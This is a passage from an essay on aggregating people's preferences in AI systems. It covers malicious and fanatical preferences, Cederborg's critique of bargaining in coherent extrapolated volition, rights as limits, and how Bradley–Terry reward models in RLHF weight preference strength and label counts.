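The philosopher R. M. Hare was reluctant to exclude any external preferences. He accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all their suffering, we ought to satisfy it. But he thought that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and that moral principles meant for ordinary life need not fit far-fetched cases. Chang replies that the desire doesn't have to be strong if enough people share it. If expelling one person harms that person by 1,000 units and benefits each hostile citizen by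 1 unit, 1,001 hostile citizens are enough to outweigh the harm. Such a ratio could easily arise among the users of an AI system that has millions of them.

Hare may still have been the more consistent utilitarian. Riley (2008) argues in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism* that utilitarians have no consistent way to exclude some satisfactions if all satisfactions differ only in amount. Goodin's work suggests a partial answer. As Chang notes, Goodin pointed out that information about why people want something is still information about their utilities. Goodin also thought people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone ashamed of envying a colleague might be glad if the system ignored the envy. But this doesn't help with someone who hates the neighbours and is happy to hate them.

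### The liberal paradox

Moralistic preferences create another problem, even when nobody is malicious. Sen's best-known example concerns a single copy of a book that a prude disapproves of and a fan would enjoy. The prude would dislike reading it, but would dislike it even more if the fan read it. The fan would enjoy reading it, though less than having the prude read it.

| | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The fan reads it |
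|---|---|---|---|
| Prude, about own reading | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Prude, about the fan's reading | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Fan, about own reading | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fan, about the prude's reading | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total with every part | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total of personal parts | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If the system counts all preferences, it gives the book to the prude, who doesn't want to read it, but if it counts only personal preferences, it gives the book to the fan. The fan also ends up with the book if each person has a right to decide what they read, because the prude will refuse it and the fan will take it. But both would rather have the prude read it, since the prude then gets −1 instead of −2 and the fan gets 2 instead of 1.

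Respecting both people's rights has therefore led to an outcome that neither prefers. Sen calls this conflict the impossibility of a Paretian liberal and concluded that the Pareto principle can't be a universal rule. Sen and Williams suggest that because a person has a right over what they read, their preference about their own reading might matter more than their preference about someone else's. In that case, even a unanimous preference for the prude to read the book may not be decisive, because it depends on preferences that deserve little weight.

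In the same volume, the economist James Mirrlees proposes ignoring some effects of this kind when a person could decide not to be unhappy about what someone else reads. This would exclude the prude's objection if the prude could easily get over it, but would still count distress that nobody could overcome. The system would also have to judge how much control people have over their feelings.

Chang defends both rights and the Pareto principle by making the rights tradeable. The prude could agree to read the book if the fan agrees not to. Until they make such a deal, each decides only about their own reading. More generally, Chang lets fairness settle conflicts between people's preferences, but not override an improvement that everyone wants. An AI system could follow this approach by giving the book to the fan unless both people asked otherwise. The residents could likewise get their vaccines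 by asking for them unanimously. This doesn't help resident 5, because the neighbours would never agree to B. The main practical difficulty is that someone might have to check that the prude reads the book.

### Telling malice from similar motives

An input filter requires the system to know why people want things. Ronald Dworkin doubted that this was always possible, even in principle. Someone may object to pornographic posters because the posters spoil the walk to the grocer, because finding them interesting is upsetting, or because the neighbours are doing something wrong and going unpunished. The same person may have all these reasons, and Dworkin thought our vocabulary for motives was too crude to separate them.

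He therefore proposed that preferences with mixed motives can justify a legal restriction only if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts. Under this rule, the law may make people travel as far for pornography as they would for stereo equipment, but it may not ban pornography. An AI system could follow a similar rule without separating anyone's motives if it could estimate how much a decision would harm the people it restricted. Riley reports that Harsanyi also accepted that the personal and external parts of a preference might be inseparable. Harsanyi responded by ruling out some choices because of their content, including those that show undue bias for or against other people's interests.

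Someone might want another person to lose something for reasons other than malice. Suppose resident 5 wants the AI system to bar a neighbour from a shared workshop. Whether the resident would still want this if circumstances changed depends on the motive.

| Motive | What would remove the wish | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Nothing, as long as the ban hurts the neighbour | No, under any of the filters |
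| Envy | Giving resident 5 an equally good workshop | No, according to Harsanyi |
| Competition for rank | Raising resident 5's standing in some other way | Unclear, since rank concerns both people |
| Just punishment | Learning that the neighbour did nothing wrong | Not if the filter excludes all external preferences |
| Fear | Making the workshop safe | Yes, since it concerns resident 5's own safety |

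If the system sees only that resident 5 prefers the ban, it can't tell which motive resident 5 has. It would have to ask about cases that differ in one circumstance at a time, or observe resident 5's choices in them. This resembles the lottery method, except that circumstances vary instead of probabilities. But resident 5's answers may be sincere and still be wrong. Harsanyi noted that people can deceive themselves about their preferences, and someone who hates a neighbour may honestly describe the feeling as fear.

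Small errors in separating the parts of a person's utility can change the decision. In the table for the five residents, A beats C by only 0.2. If ill will accounted for 4.7 rather than 5 of resident 5's 6 units for C, C would win by 4.1 to 4. If resident 5's ill will were instead proportional to the neighbours' losses, with a weight of −2 on each neighbour's welfare, it would still account for 8 of resident 5's units for B, but only 2.4 of those for C. With the ill will removed, B would score 2 and C would score 6.4, so the system would pick C. Resident 5's overall utilities are 0, 10 and 6 in each of these cases, so the system could not work out which option to choose from those utilities alone, even if it knew them perfectly.

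Competition for rank is especially hard to handle. Russell points out that pride and envy have the same mathematical form as malice. Suppose Alice cares about her own welfare and also about how far she is ahead of Bob:

Alice's utility = her welfare + 0.5 × (her welfare − Bob's welfare) = 1.5 × her welfare − 0.5 × Bob's welfare

The last term looks exactly like a wish to harm Bob. If the system removes only that term, Alice is left with 1.5 times her welfare, so her claim on resources is 50% larger than that of someone who doesn't care about rank. To remove the comparison completely, the system must also remove the extra 0.5 that comes from pride. But Alice's choices can't show whether the 0.5 comes from pride or from a strong preference about her own life, because both give the same formula.

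Removing every preference that involves comparison with others would also discard some that most people consider harmless. A runner who wants to win a race wants the other runners to lose, and many people want a good job partly for the status it brings.

### Choosing the filter

The choice of filter can decide the result. Suppose neighbour 1 is resident 5's sister. She has the same personal preferences as the other neighbours, but she also gives resident 5's personal welfare a weight of 0.5. Her concern adds 1 to B and 0.5 to C.

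| Preferences that the system counts | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 4 | 11 | 9.3 | B |
| All except antisocial ones | 4 | 3 | 4.3 | C |
| Personal ones only | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | A |

Hare's approach picks B, Russell's filter picks C, and Harsanyi's later filter picks A. To avoid imposing a moral view on the residents, the designer might prefer to choose a filter by adding up their moral opinions. But someone would still have to make moral judgements when designing that procedure, including who takes part and whether stronger opinions count for more.

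Letting the residents vote on the filter is circular, because an opinion about whose preferences should count is itself an external preference. The vote would count preferences that the winning filter might exclude. A designer who lets residents express only personal preferences has already chosen the strictest filter.

Dworkin accepts that a procedure for choosing a constitution could, without contradicting itself, count everyone's political views equally, including a Nazi's. But a hostile majority could then choose a constitution that counts its own hostility. Four neighbours who despised resident 5 could outvote resident 5 on the filter as well as on the options. To protect resident 5, the designer would have to exclude antisocial preferences before the vote and be ready to defend that decision on moral grounds.

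## Fanatical preferences and bargaining under threat of harm

Some people want others harmed on principle, without feeling any spite towards them. They believe that heretics, or members of some race, ought to suffer, and they would accept the same treatment if they turned out to belong to that group. R. M. Hare called such people fanatics. A filter that removes malice and envy may miss their preferences, because their motive is a moral conviction. Hare's *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, looks for arguments against people who trample on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal.

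### Hare's fanatic

Hare's usual argument against harming others relies on consistency. In his view, anyone who makes a moral judgement must make the same judgement about every similar case, whoever is affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. B may want to imprison A. But if B says he ought to imprison A, he must accept that C ought to imprison him too, and most people in his position would rather withdraw the judgement.

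A fanatic would not withdraw it. If B really believes that debtors deserve prison, he will agree to go there himself. Likewise, Oliveira (2021) explains in *Fanático moral* that a consistent Nazi who learned that he and his family were Jewish would agree to go to the extermination camp with them. The fanatic makes no logical mistake, so an appeal to consistency alone can't refute him.

Hare answered in 1963 that such people are rare. He thought most fanatics are "impure", meaning that they reason badly, don't know the facts or fail to imagine what their victims suffer, and would give up their ideal if someone corrected the error. Pure fanatics make none of these errors and keep their ideal anyway. Hare expected there to be very few of them, and thought they could do great harm only by deceiving many other people.

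In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare tried to give a stronger answer. He argued that if you fully understand what someone else wants, you will want the same thing, just as strongly, to happen if you were in their place. Replying to J. L. Mackie in Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984), he wrote that anyone who fully knew what it is like to burn at the stake would want to avoid it as much as the person burning does. On this view, a fanatic must weigh the victim's wishes as if they were his own, and the fanatic's own ideal counts only as one more preference.

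Hare concluded that a fanatic who thinks clearly and still disagrees with utilitarianism is impossible even in theory, as Munzer (1984) reports in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*. Either the fanatic's side has the weaker preferences, and he must give up his ideal, or it has the stronger ones, and utilitarianism agrees with him. Hare considered the second case unlikely in practice, since few people care about an ideal as much as its victims care about their lives. Oliveira adds that the utilitarian total would also include the preferences of everyone else whom the persecution appalled.

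*Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* objects to this reliance on the facts, arguing that Hare lets "fortunate contingent facts" take the place of moral arguments. If a heretic asks why nobody may torture him, Hare would answer that too few people want to, or that they don't want to strongly enough. That seems like the wrong reason, and it would stop applying if the fanatics recruited enough members.

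Munzer also doubts that Hare can derive utilitarianism from the logic of moral words, and thinks it rests on a moral intuition instead. A determined fanatic could refuse to weigh preferences as Hare asks. He could hold that a heretic's wish to escape punishment should have no weight, even if he became a heretic himself. That principle applies to everyone equally, just as Hare's does.

Hare could point out that he did not want people to decide each case by comparing the strength of preferences. In his reply to Mackie, he imagines that Tom is consumed with desire for Ann, who would only slightly rather refuse him. Hare says that Ann still has a right to refuse, because a firm rule against rape serves people's interests best overall. He thought that humans need such rules partly because weighing everyone's preferences is extremely difficult, and that only God, or an imagined "archangel", could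 do it perfectly. This makes his defence of rights less useful for AI, because a system that became better at weighing preferences would have less reason to follow firm rules.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and the moral parliament

Fanatics can also gain power when a system settles conflicts by bargaining instead of adding up preferences. This problem was found in a version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that works out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. The AI would act on those wishes only to the extent that most people's agreed.

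We often extrapolate other people's wishes in small ways. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator contains only lemonade, you might bring lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. Extrapolation should also remove some hostile wishes, since someone who wants revenge on a rival family might change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation.

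Some conflicts would probably remain. If people still disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI should leave their pizzas alone. But Yudkowsky did not want a majority to decide everything else. Arbital explains that a few people with a strong preference might counterbalance many with a weak one. Most people would have little to gain from hurting animals, so animal-rights activists could expect the AI to protect animals without seizing control of it first. Arbital cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's moral parliament as a model that gives strong minority preferences this kind of influence.

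Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the parliament in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reprints Bostrom's description. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. They act as if an option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

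The pretence stops a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. In Bostrom's example, a person assigns 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to utilitarianism. The egoist delegates have a reason to make concessions on whatever the utilitarians care about most, so the person might live selfishly but give some money to prevent human extinction.

When CEV uses a parliament, the delegates represent people instead of theories. Each delegate judges possible agreements by one person's preferences among gambles, so nobody has to put different people's utilities on one scale.

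### How fanatics gain power in the parliament

In 2023, Thomas Cederborg showed that the pretended lottery gives extra power to people who want others hurt. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* assumes that every delegate represents one person perfectly. A tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The delegates then reason as follows:

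1. The fanatics' delegates believe that each vote for the maximum punishment makes it more likely, so they will vote for it unless they get a better offer.
2. The heretics' delegates believe this too. They would rather accept a lesser punishment than face even a small chance of the maximum.
3. The fanatics would rather have a large chance of the lesser punishment than a small chance of the maximum.
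4. Both sides therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The parliament never holds a lottery, so a few votes could never have brought about the maximum punishment. The heretics' delegates give in only because they falsely believe that a lottery will decide the vote.

Bostrom stipulated that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but this doesn't help, because the fanatics sincerely want the maximum punishment and would vote for it even if nobody offered them anything.

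There is also no fixed limit on how bad the lesser punishment can be, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them all.

Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. He supposes that 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. If Heaven is worth 1 to each of the others and Hell is worth −100, the lottery is worth

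0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

Getting nothing is worth 0, so the other 99 per cent would give up the entire future to avoid the lottery. If Hell were 1,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and they would accept something nine times as bad as Heaven is good to avoid it.

Yudkowsky calls preferences like these negatively skewed, because the same resources can harm a person far more than they can help them. If a share p of people want Hell for the rest, the lottery is worse than nothing once Hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as Heaven is good. That ratio is 99 if 1 per cent of people want Hell for the rest, and almost a million if one person in a million does. Even the larger ratio may not be safe, because a very powerful AI would determine how bad Hell could get.

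He concluded that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### A case with five people

One reader of Cederborg's post suggested that the same thing could happen with five people. Suppose four of them like cake and hate beatings, while the fifth cares only about hurting the other four. All four get cake if any of them wins the lottery, and a beating if the fifth wins.

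| | Each of the four | The fifth | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake for the four | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A lesser harm | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| A beating | −10 | 10 | −30 |
| The lottery | −1.2 | 2 | −2.8 |

The lottery is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 to each of the four and 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the fifth. All five prefer the certainty of the lesser harm to the lottery, so they can all agree to it. A utilitarian sum would give the four their cake, so in this case it protects them better than the bargain does, even though critics of Hare found its protection too weak.

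The four might bargain harder by offering a two-thirds chance of the lesser harm and a one-third chance of cake. The fifth values this offer at 2, and each of the four values it at about −0.33. The fifth will refuse anything worth less than 2, so this is the best the four can do, and it is still worse for them than nothing happening.

The fifth's power doesn't depend on having an intense preference. Dividing all the fifth's utilities by 100 makes the lottery worth 0.02 and the lesser harm worth 0.03, so the fifth still accepts the same deal. Someone who mildly enjoys hurting people and cares about nothing else therefore has as much power as a zealot. Even if Hare was right that very strong fanatical preferences are rare, that would not protect the four. They are vulnerable because a beating is much worse for them than cake is good, and because they have nothing harmless to offer the fifth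 instead.

### Starting the bargaining from somewhere else

The disagreement point is the outcome assumed if the parties to a bargain fail to agree. In the parliament, it is the lottery. A participant in the discussion under *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thought this was the natural choice, because the delegates expect it if nobody trades votes. Another suggested starting from the way a typical person lives, which might include being kind to one's family and telling white lies, but not murder.

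If the disagreement point is that nothing happens, the threat disappears. The four can get 0 by refusing to agree, so they have no reason to accept a lesser harm worth −1. They can also get their cake, since the fifth loses nothing if they do.

But if every agreement must be unanimous, the fifth still has a veto. Someone who even slightly disliked the others having cake could stop them from getting any. Cederborg uses a similar case to criticise a version of the parliament in which the AI may do only what everyone prefers to having no AI. In his example, Bob thinks a powerful AI would have a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no AI than one that neglected this duty. Dave is a heretic who would rather have no AI than be punished. No AI can satisfy both, so two people can stop an AI from helping billions of others.

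One reply is that people like Bob may accept a trade. A critic imagined nine heretics and a fanatic with a button that makes twenty cakes. The fanatic loses 1 unit of utility for every cake a heretic gets and gains 1 for every cake of his own. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, and everyone is better off. This division is unfair to the heretics but much better than a punishment.

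Bob's objection may also be only instrumental. If there were no heretics, he wouldn't mind an AI that never punished anyone, so perhaps he really just wants heretics to suffer. In that case, an AI that leaves them alone makes things no worse for him, because they already go unpunished. Cederborg answers that Bob cares intrinsically about who determines the world's future. This is plausible, since many people would object to a tyrant even if his policies were good.

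The critic also argued that Bob's objection must have a limit, since he would accept an otherwise useless AI if it punished enough heretics. But that doesn't help if the only concession he will accept is the punishment that Dave refuses.

Reflection might remove such preferences. CEV uses extrapolated wishes, and heresy may mean nothing to people who know the truth about the universe. The critic thought this only 20 per cent likely, but expected other solutions, and gave a 20 per cent chance that people like Bob would block every improvement. Cederborg replied that reflection would have to change everyone like Bob, because one person can block an agreement. This is a good argument against a strict veto, but a weaker one against a rule that lets a large majority overrule a few people who refuse every offer.

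Changing the disagreement point can also give poor results in more familiar conflicts. A thief can veto prison if the disagreement point is that nobody punishes him, but not if it is that the courts carry on as usual. A child can refuse school if the disagreement point is that everyone does as they like, but has no protection from violent parents if it is that parents decide. An attack that a bystander wants to stop will continue unless someone intervenes, so the AI would have to offer the attacker something in return for agreeing to stop. Using the present situation as the disagreement point removes any new threat that the AI's power would create, but leaves people with the threats they can already make.

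### Giving people a say over preferences about them

Cederborg traces the parliament's problem to a lack of control. Steve, one person among billions, has no meaningful influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. Cederborg proposes ignoring any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule applies to preferences about everyone else.

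Under this rule, the AI ignores the fifth person's wish to beat the other four and gives them cake. The rule applies whether the wish comes from malice or principle, so it also works against sincere fanatics. It should also exclude Bob's objection to sparing Dave, although Bob might insist that his preference is about the AI.

The thief would not approve of other people's wish to make him suffer for his crime, so that wish doesn't count. But people's wish not to be robbed is about themselves, so it counts, and the AI could lock him up to satisfy it. The rule therefore allows imprisonment for public protection but not for retribution. If "approve" refers to the thief's considered view rather than his feelings on the day he is sentenced, he might approve of a general system of punishment that protects him from other thieves.

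A parent's wish for a child to go to school shows concern for the child, so it counts even if the child disagrees. But a parent who beats a child to save the child's soul may also be showing concern, as may an inquisitor who burns heretics to save them from hell. Cederborg thinks that essentially any common-sense reading of the rule would remove the threat of maximum punishment. That seems right for fanatics who want heretics to suffer forever, but less clear for those who hurt people for their own good. The AI could reject the inquisitor's view of what is good for heretics, but it would then be relying on its own view of their well-being.

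The attacker disapproves of the bystander's wish to stop the attack, while the victim presumably approves. If the attacker's disapproval is enough to exclude the wish, the rule prevents people from defending each other. But if concern for the victim is enough to include it, a fanatic can say that heretics must be punished to protect the children they might corrupt. The rule needs some way to tell these cases apart, perhaps based on whether the heretics really endanger anyone.

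In January 2025, Cederborg presented the lack of control as a problem with many alignment targets (the goals that designers might give an AI). The 2023 post had already extended the criticism to any "Group AI" (an AI that does what a group wants, whatever the method). Its examples include every version of CEV and the majority-vote AI that Elon Musk once advocated.

These systems share a weakness, but they don't all give fanatics the same power. A majority-vote AI would ignore one person who wanted to beat four others, but would obey three people who wanted to beat two. With the utilities in the table, a utilitarian AI would make the same two choices. The beating has a total utility of −30 in the first case and 3 × 10 − 2 × 10 = 10 in the second, where giving the two victims cake would total only 2. Only the lottery lets a tiny minority without very strong preferences extract concessions from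 everyone else. Steve's lack of influence is dangerous only if enough people want to hurt him, or if a few do and the rule gives them leverage. Cederborg still thinks the possible outcomes are so bad that almost anyone should oppose the launch of such an AI. One reader liked the argument but doubted that a real superintelligence's values would be as clean and easy to analyse as those in the proposal.

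### Rights as limits

Designers could instead give people rights that no preference can override, as Dworkin proposed for external preferences. Russell appeals to such a right in his remark to Gardels about religious beliefs that require killing you, but he also describes it as an upper bound on the weight of the belief. The two can give different results. Suppose the system gives your interest in living a weight of 1,000 and caps the weight of each believer's wish to kill you at 1. Your interest outweighs the wishes of 999 believers, but not those of 1,001. A right forbids the killing however many people want it, so it is the kind of answer Hare's critics asked for.

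Rights also change what people can bargain over. If they forbid both the beating and the lesser harm, the fifth person has nothing to threaten the others with. Forbidding only the beating would still help a great deal. The lesser harm then becomes the fifth person's favourite option, and the lottery is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 to each of the four and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the fifth. No deal makes both sides better off than the lottery, so the delegates vote for their favourites and cake wins by four votes to one.

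A designer can therefore take away most of the fanatics' power without forbidding every harm. But the list of forbidden harms has to include the worst ones the AI could cause, and a very intelligent AI might think of some that the designer missed.

Rights handle the three familiar conflicts better than the other remedies, but they need exceptions. A right to liberty must allow prison after a fair trial, while a right against torture can protect even the guilty. A right not to be beaten protects children from parents who mean well, which a test of concern may not do. Children's right to liberty, however, must allow for school. Russell's remark was about beliefs that require killing you "for no other good reason", and that qualification presumably allows the bystander to use force against the attacker. People have worked out many such exceptions over centuries of law. These exceptions differ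 between countries, and an AI system would need to learn them or have its designers write them down.

Rights can also conflict with each other. In Frey's collection, Hare argues that most rights must therefore be open to exceptions, and he would settle these conflicts by giving equal weight to everyone's equal preferences. If an AI system used this method, enough fanatics could still outweigh their victims whenever they could present their demand as a right.

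## What a reward model trained on human comparisons does with preference strength

Developers who train a language model on human feedback record which response an annotator prefers but not how strongly, so they can't directly add up the strengths of preferences. Strength still affects the result, because annotators choose more consistently when they care more. How much strength matters depends on the statistical model that turns the comparisons into a reward.

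### The Bradley–Terry model

Most developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y a reward r(y) and assumes that an annotator prefers y to another response z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance of winning. That chance rises to 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and to more than 99 per cent for a difference of 5.

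Developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising a loss, which for each comparison is

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

The loss is 0.31 if the winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the two are equal, and 1.31 if the winner's is 1 lower. Raising the winner's reward or lowering the loser's therefore reduces the loss. When annotators disagree, a change that reduces the loss on some comparisons increases it on others, and the fitted rewards are the ones that minimise the total.

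### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda scores

A response's Borda score is the average chance that an annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar voting rule in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that if developers have unlimited comparisons for one prompt and can give each response any reward, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score.

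Raise the reward of one response y very slightly. For each alternative z, the average loss changes in proportion to

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − (actual chance that an annotator prefers y to z)

At the minimum, no small change can reduce the loss, so these differences must average to zero over all the alternatives. The average predicted chance that y is preferred therefore equals the average actual chance, which is y's Borda score. For a response with reward t, the average predicted chance is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over every z, which always rises with t. So the rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

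This proof shows that, with unlimited comparisons and unrestricted rewards, reward fitting aggregates preferences by Borda's rule. Ernst Zermelo found the equality in the middle of the proof in 1929, while working out how to rank the players in a tournament.

### How strength enters, and where it stops counting

Suppose each resident also chooses according to the Bradley–Terry curve, with their own utilities in place of the rewards. Each of the four neighbours has a utility gap of 1 and picks A over B 73 per cent of the time. Resident 5 has a gap of 10 and picks B about 99.995 per cent of the time. If all five supply the same number of labels, A wins about 58.5 per cent of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.731). The reward model therefore ranks A above B, although the sum of utilities favours B by 10 to 4.

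| Resident 5's gap | Chance that resident 5 picks B | A's share of all comparisons | Larger total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 68.5% | A |
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | A |
| 2 | 88.1% | 60.9% | A |
| 5 | 99.3% | 58.6% | B |
| 10 | 99.995% | 58.5% | B |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 58.5% | B |

Resident 5 can do no more than pick B every time, so a gap of 1,000 has almost the same effect as a gap of 5. Each neighbour's choices are 23 percentage points away from an even split, and resident 5's can be at most 50 points away. If each resident provides the same number of labels, resident 5 can therefore outweigh two neighbours but never three. The method's fault is that it gives very strong preferences too little weight, so the worry that one of them could settle everything doesn't apply here.

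The result also differs from a majority vote, because people with weak preferences often choose against them. In the road example, 990 commuters had a gap of 0.01 and ten homeowners had a gap of 10. Each commuter would pick the road only 50.25 per cent of the time, so the road would win about 49.7 per cent of all comparisons and the homes would survive. The ten homeowners could outweigh about 2,000 commuters this way, compared with 10,000 under the sum and nine under a majority vote.

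When the gaps in utility are small, the curve is almost straight, so the comparisons track the sum of utilities quite well. If we divided all five residents' utilities by 20, everyone would choose more erratically, and B would win 51.4 per cent of the comparisons with A. Resident 5 therefore does better when the annotators are less reliable.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the saturation as a change in users' weights. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of a response's features and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The standard fit then recovers a weighted average of users' preferences, in which each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. Users who waver therefore get much more weight than users who always know what they want, whose variance is close to zero. Under these assumptions,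 a user's weight shrinks only about as fast as their preference grows, so their total contribution levels off instead of disappearing. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that the fit ignores the strongest preferences altogether in the limit.

All these figures depend on using one curve for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model has a built-in unit for comparing people, since it defines a gap of 1 as the gap at which a person chooses the same way 73 per cent of the time. If resident 5 is simply more careful than the neighbours and makes fewer slips, the model will estimate a larger gap even though the preference is no stronger. Using one curve is therefore a form of normalisation, although nobody has to choose it explicitly.

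### The compromise wins, unless someone paraphrases B

With C included, the residents' comparisons come out as follows.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 58.5% | 46.0% | 52.2% |
| B | 41.5% | – | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| C | 54.0% | 53.8% | – | 53.9% |

C has the highest reward. The neighbours prefer A to C by only 0.3, so they pick C fairly often, and resident 5 picks C over A almost every time. B has the largest total utility but the lowest reward. As Halpern and colleagues note, Borda's rule favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose, and critics have long complained that this rewards blandness.

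The Borda score also depends on which alternatives the developers include. Suppose the language model produces two versions of B that differ only in wording. Two of A's three rivals are now versions of B, which A beats comfortably. A's score rises to 54.3 per cent while C's stays at about 53.9, so A has the highest reward although nobody's preferences have changed. This is a practical problem because language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. It works only relative to a chosen measure of similarity.

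Some developers ask several annotators to compare each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Responses then rank by how many of these comparisons they win, a method known as Copeland's rule, so a win with 51 per cent of annotators counts as much as a win with 99 per cent.

Later training can magnify a small difference in reward. If the training works perfectly, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. If A and B are the only responses and A wins 58.5 per cent of the comparisons, A's fitted reward is 0.34 higher than B's. This difference multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.4 if β is 1, but by about 31 if β is 10, so the finished system can end up choosing A almost every time.

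### Influence through the number of labels

The loss adds up comparisons, not people, so someone who supplies more labels has more influence. B overtakes A in their direct comparisons once resident 5 supplies about 32 per cent of the labels. If resident 5 supplies half, A's share of those comparisons falls to about 37 per cent, and B ranks first among all three responses, with a Borda score of 65 per cent against 53 for C and 33 for A.

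Resident 5 doesn't need a strong preference to do this. Suppose the gap were only 1, so that the sum favoured A by 4 to 1. With 60 per cent of the labels, resident 5 would make B win 55 per cent of the comparisons. A single party can therefore dominate a reward model by supplying more labels than everyone else, however little it cares about the outcome. If annotators are volunteers, the people who care most may also label most, and preference strength would then affect the model indirectly. Among paid annotators, the number of labels probably depends more on hours worked.

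Developers can correct for this by giving each person's labels the same total weight, but only if they know who supplied each label. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that large preference datasets are often anonymous or contain very few comparisons per person. To train for the worst-off group instead of the average, developers must also at least know or infer which group each label came from.

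### Why single comparisons cannot reveal total welfare

A developer who wants to maximise the sum cannot correct for the curve by collecting more anonymous comparisons between A and B. Five other people who all prefer A to B by 0.34 would pick A in 58.5 per cent of comparisons, the same share as the five residents, so the developer could not tell the two groups apart. Yet B has the higher sum by 6 among the residents, while A has the higher sum by 1.7 in the other group.

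Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist whenever the chance of choosing a response is not a straight-line function of the utility gap. If it were, one could calculate the average gap from the average choice. With a curve, a few strong preferences on one side can produce the same average choice as a slight preference that everyone shares.

If developers could ask the same known person about the same pair many times, they could in principle work out that person's gap from how often they gave each answer. But resident 5 would pick A only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 12 would require a very large number of answers.

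*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much welfare can be lost because this information is missing. The paper assumes that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks one response over another with probability σ(η × gap), where η measures how sharply choices respond to utility. The residents fit this description if we divide all their utilities by ten and set η to 10. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that users could end up with a fifth of the highest achievable average utility.

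| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion when the system must stay close to its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | At least about η for large η, and at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Any rule, with one comparison per user | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

The limit in the last row comes from a population with an intense minority. Let η be 10, and suppose 4.8 per cent of users give one special response utility 1 and every other response 0. The other 95.2 per cent give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special response, while the majority picks the alternative only 52.5 per cent of the time. These effects cancel, so every response wins exactly half its comparisons against every other. The special response has an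 average utility of about 0.048, five times that of any other, but the comparisons can't be used to identify it. With many responses to choose from, any rule will probably miss it.

If each user makes two or more comparisons, a better rule might find the special response from patterns in each user's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that treats a response as no better than a random pick if it loses every head-to-head contest. Standard RLHF and Nash learning are both rules of this kind.

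### Nash learning from human feedback

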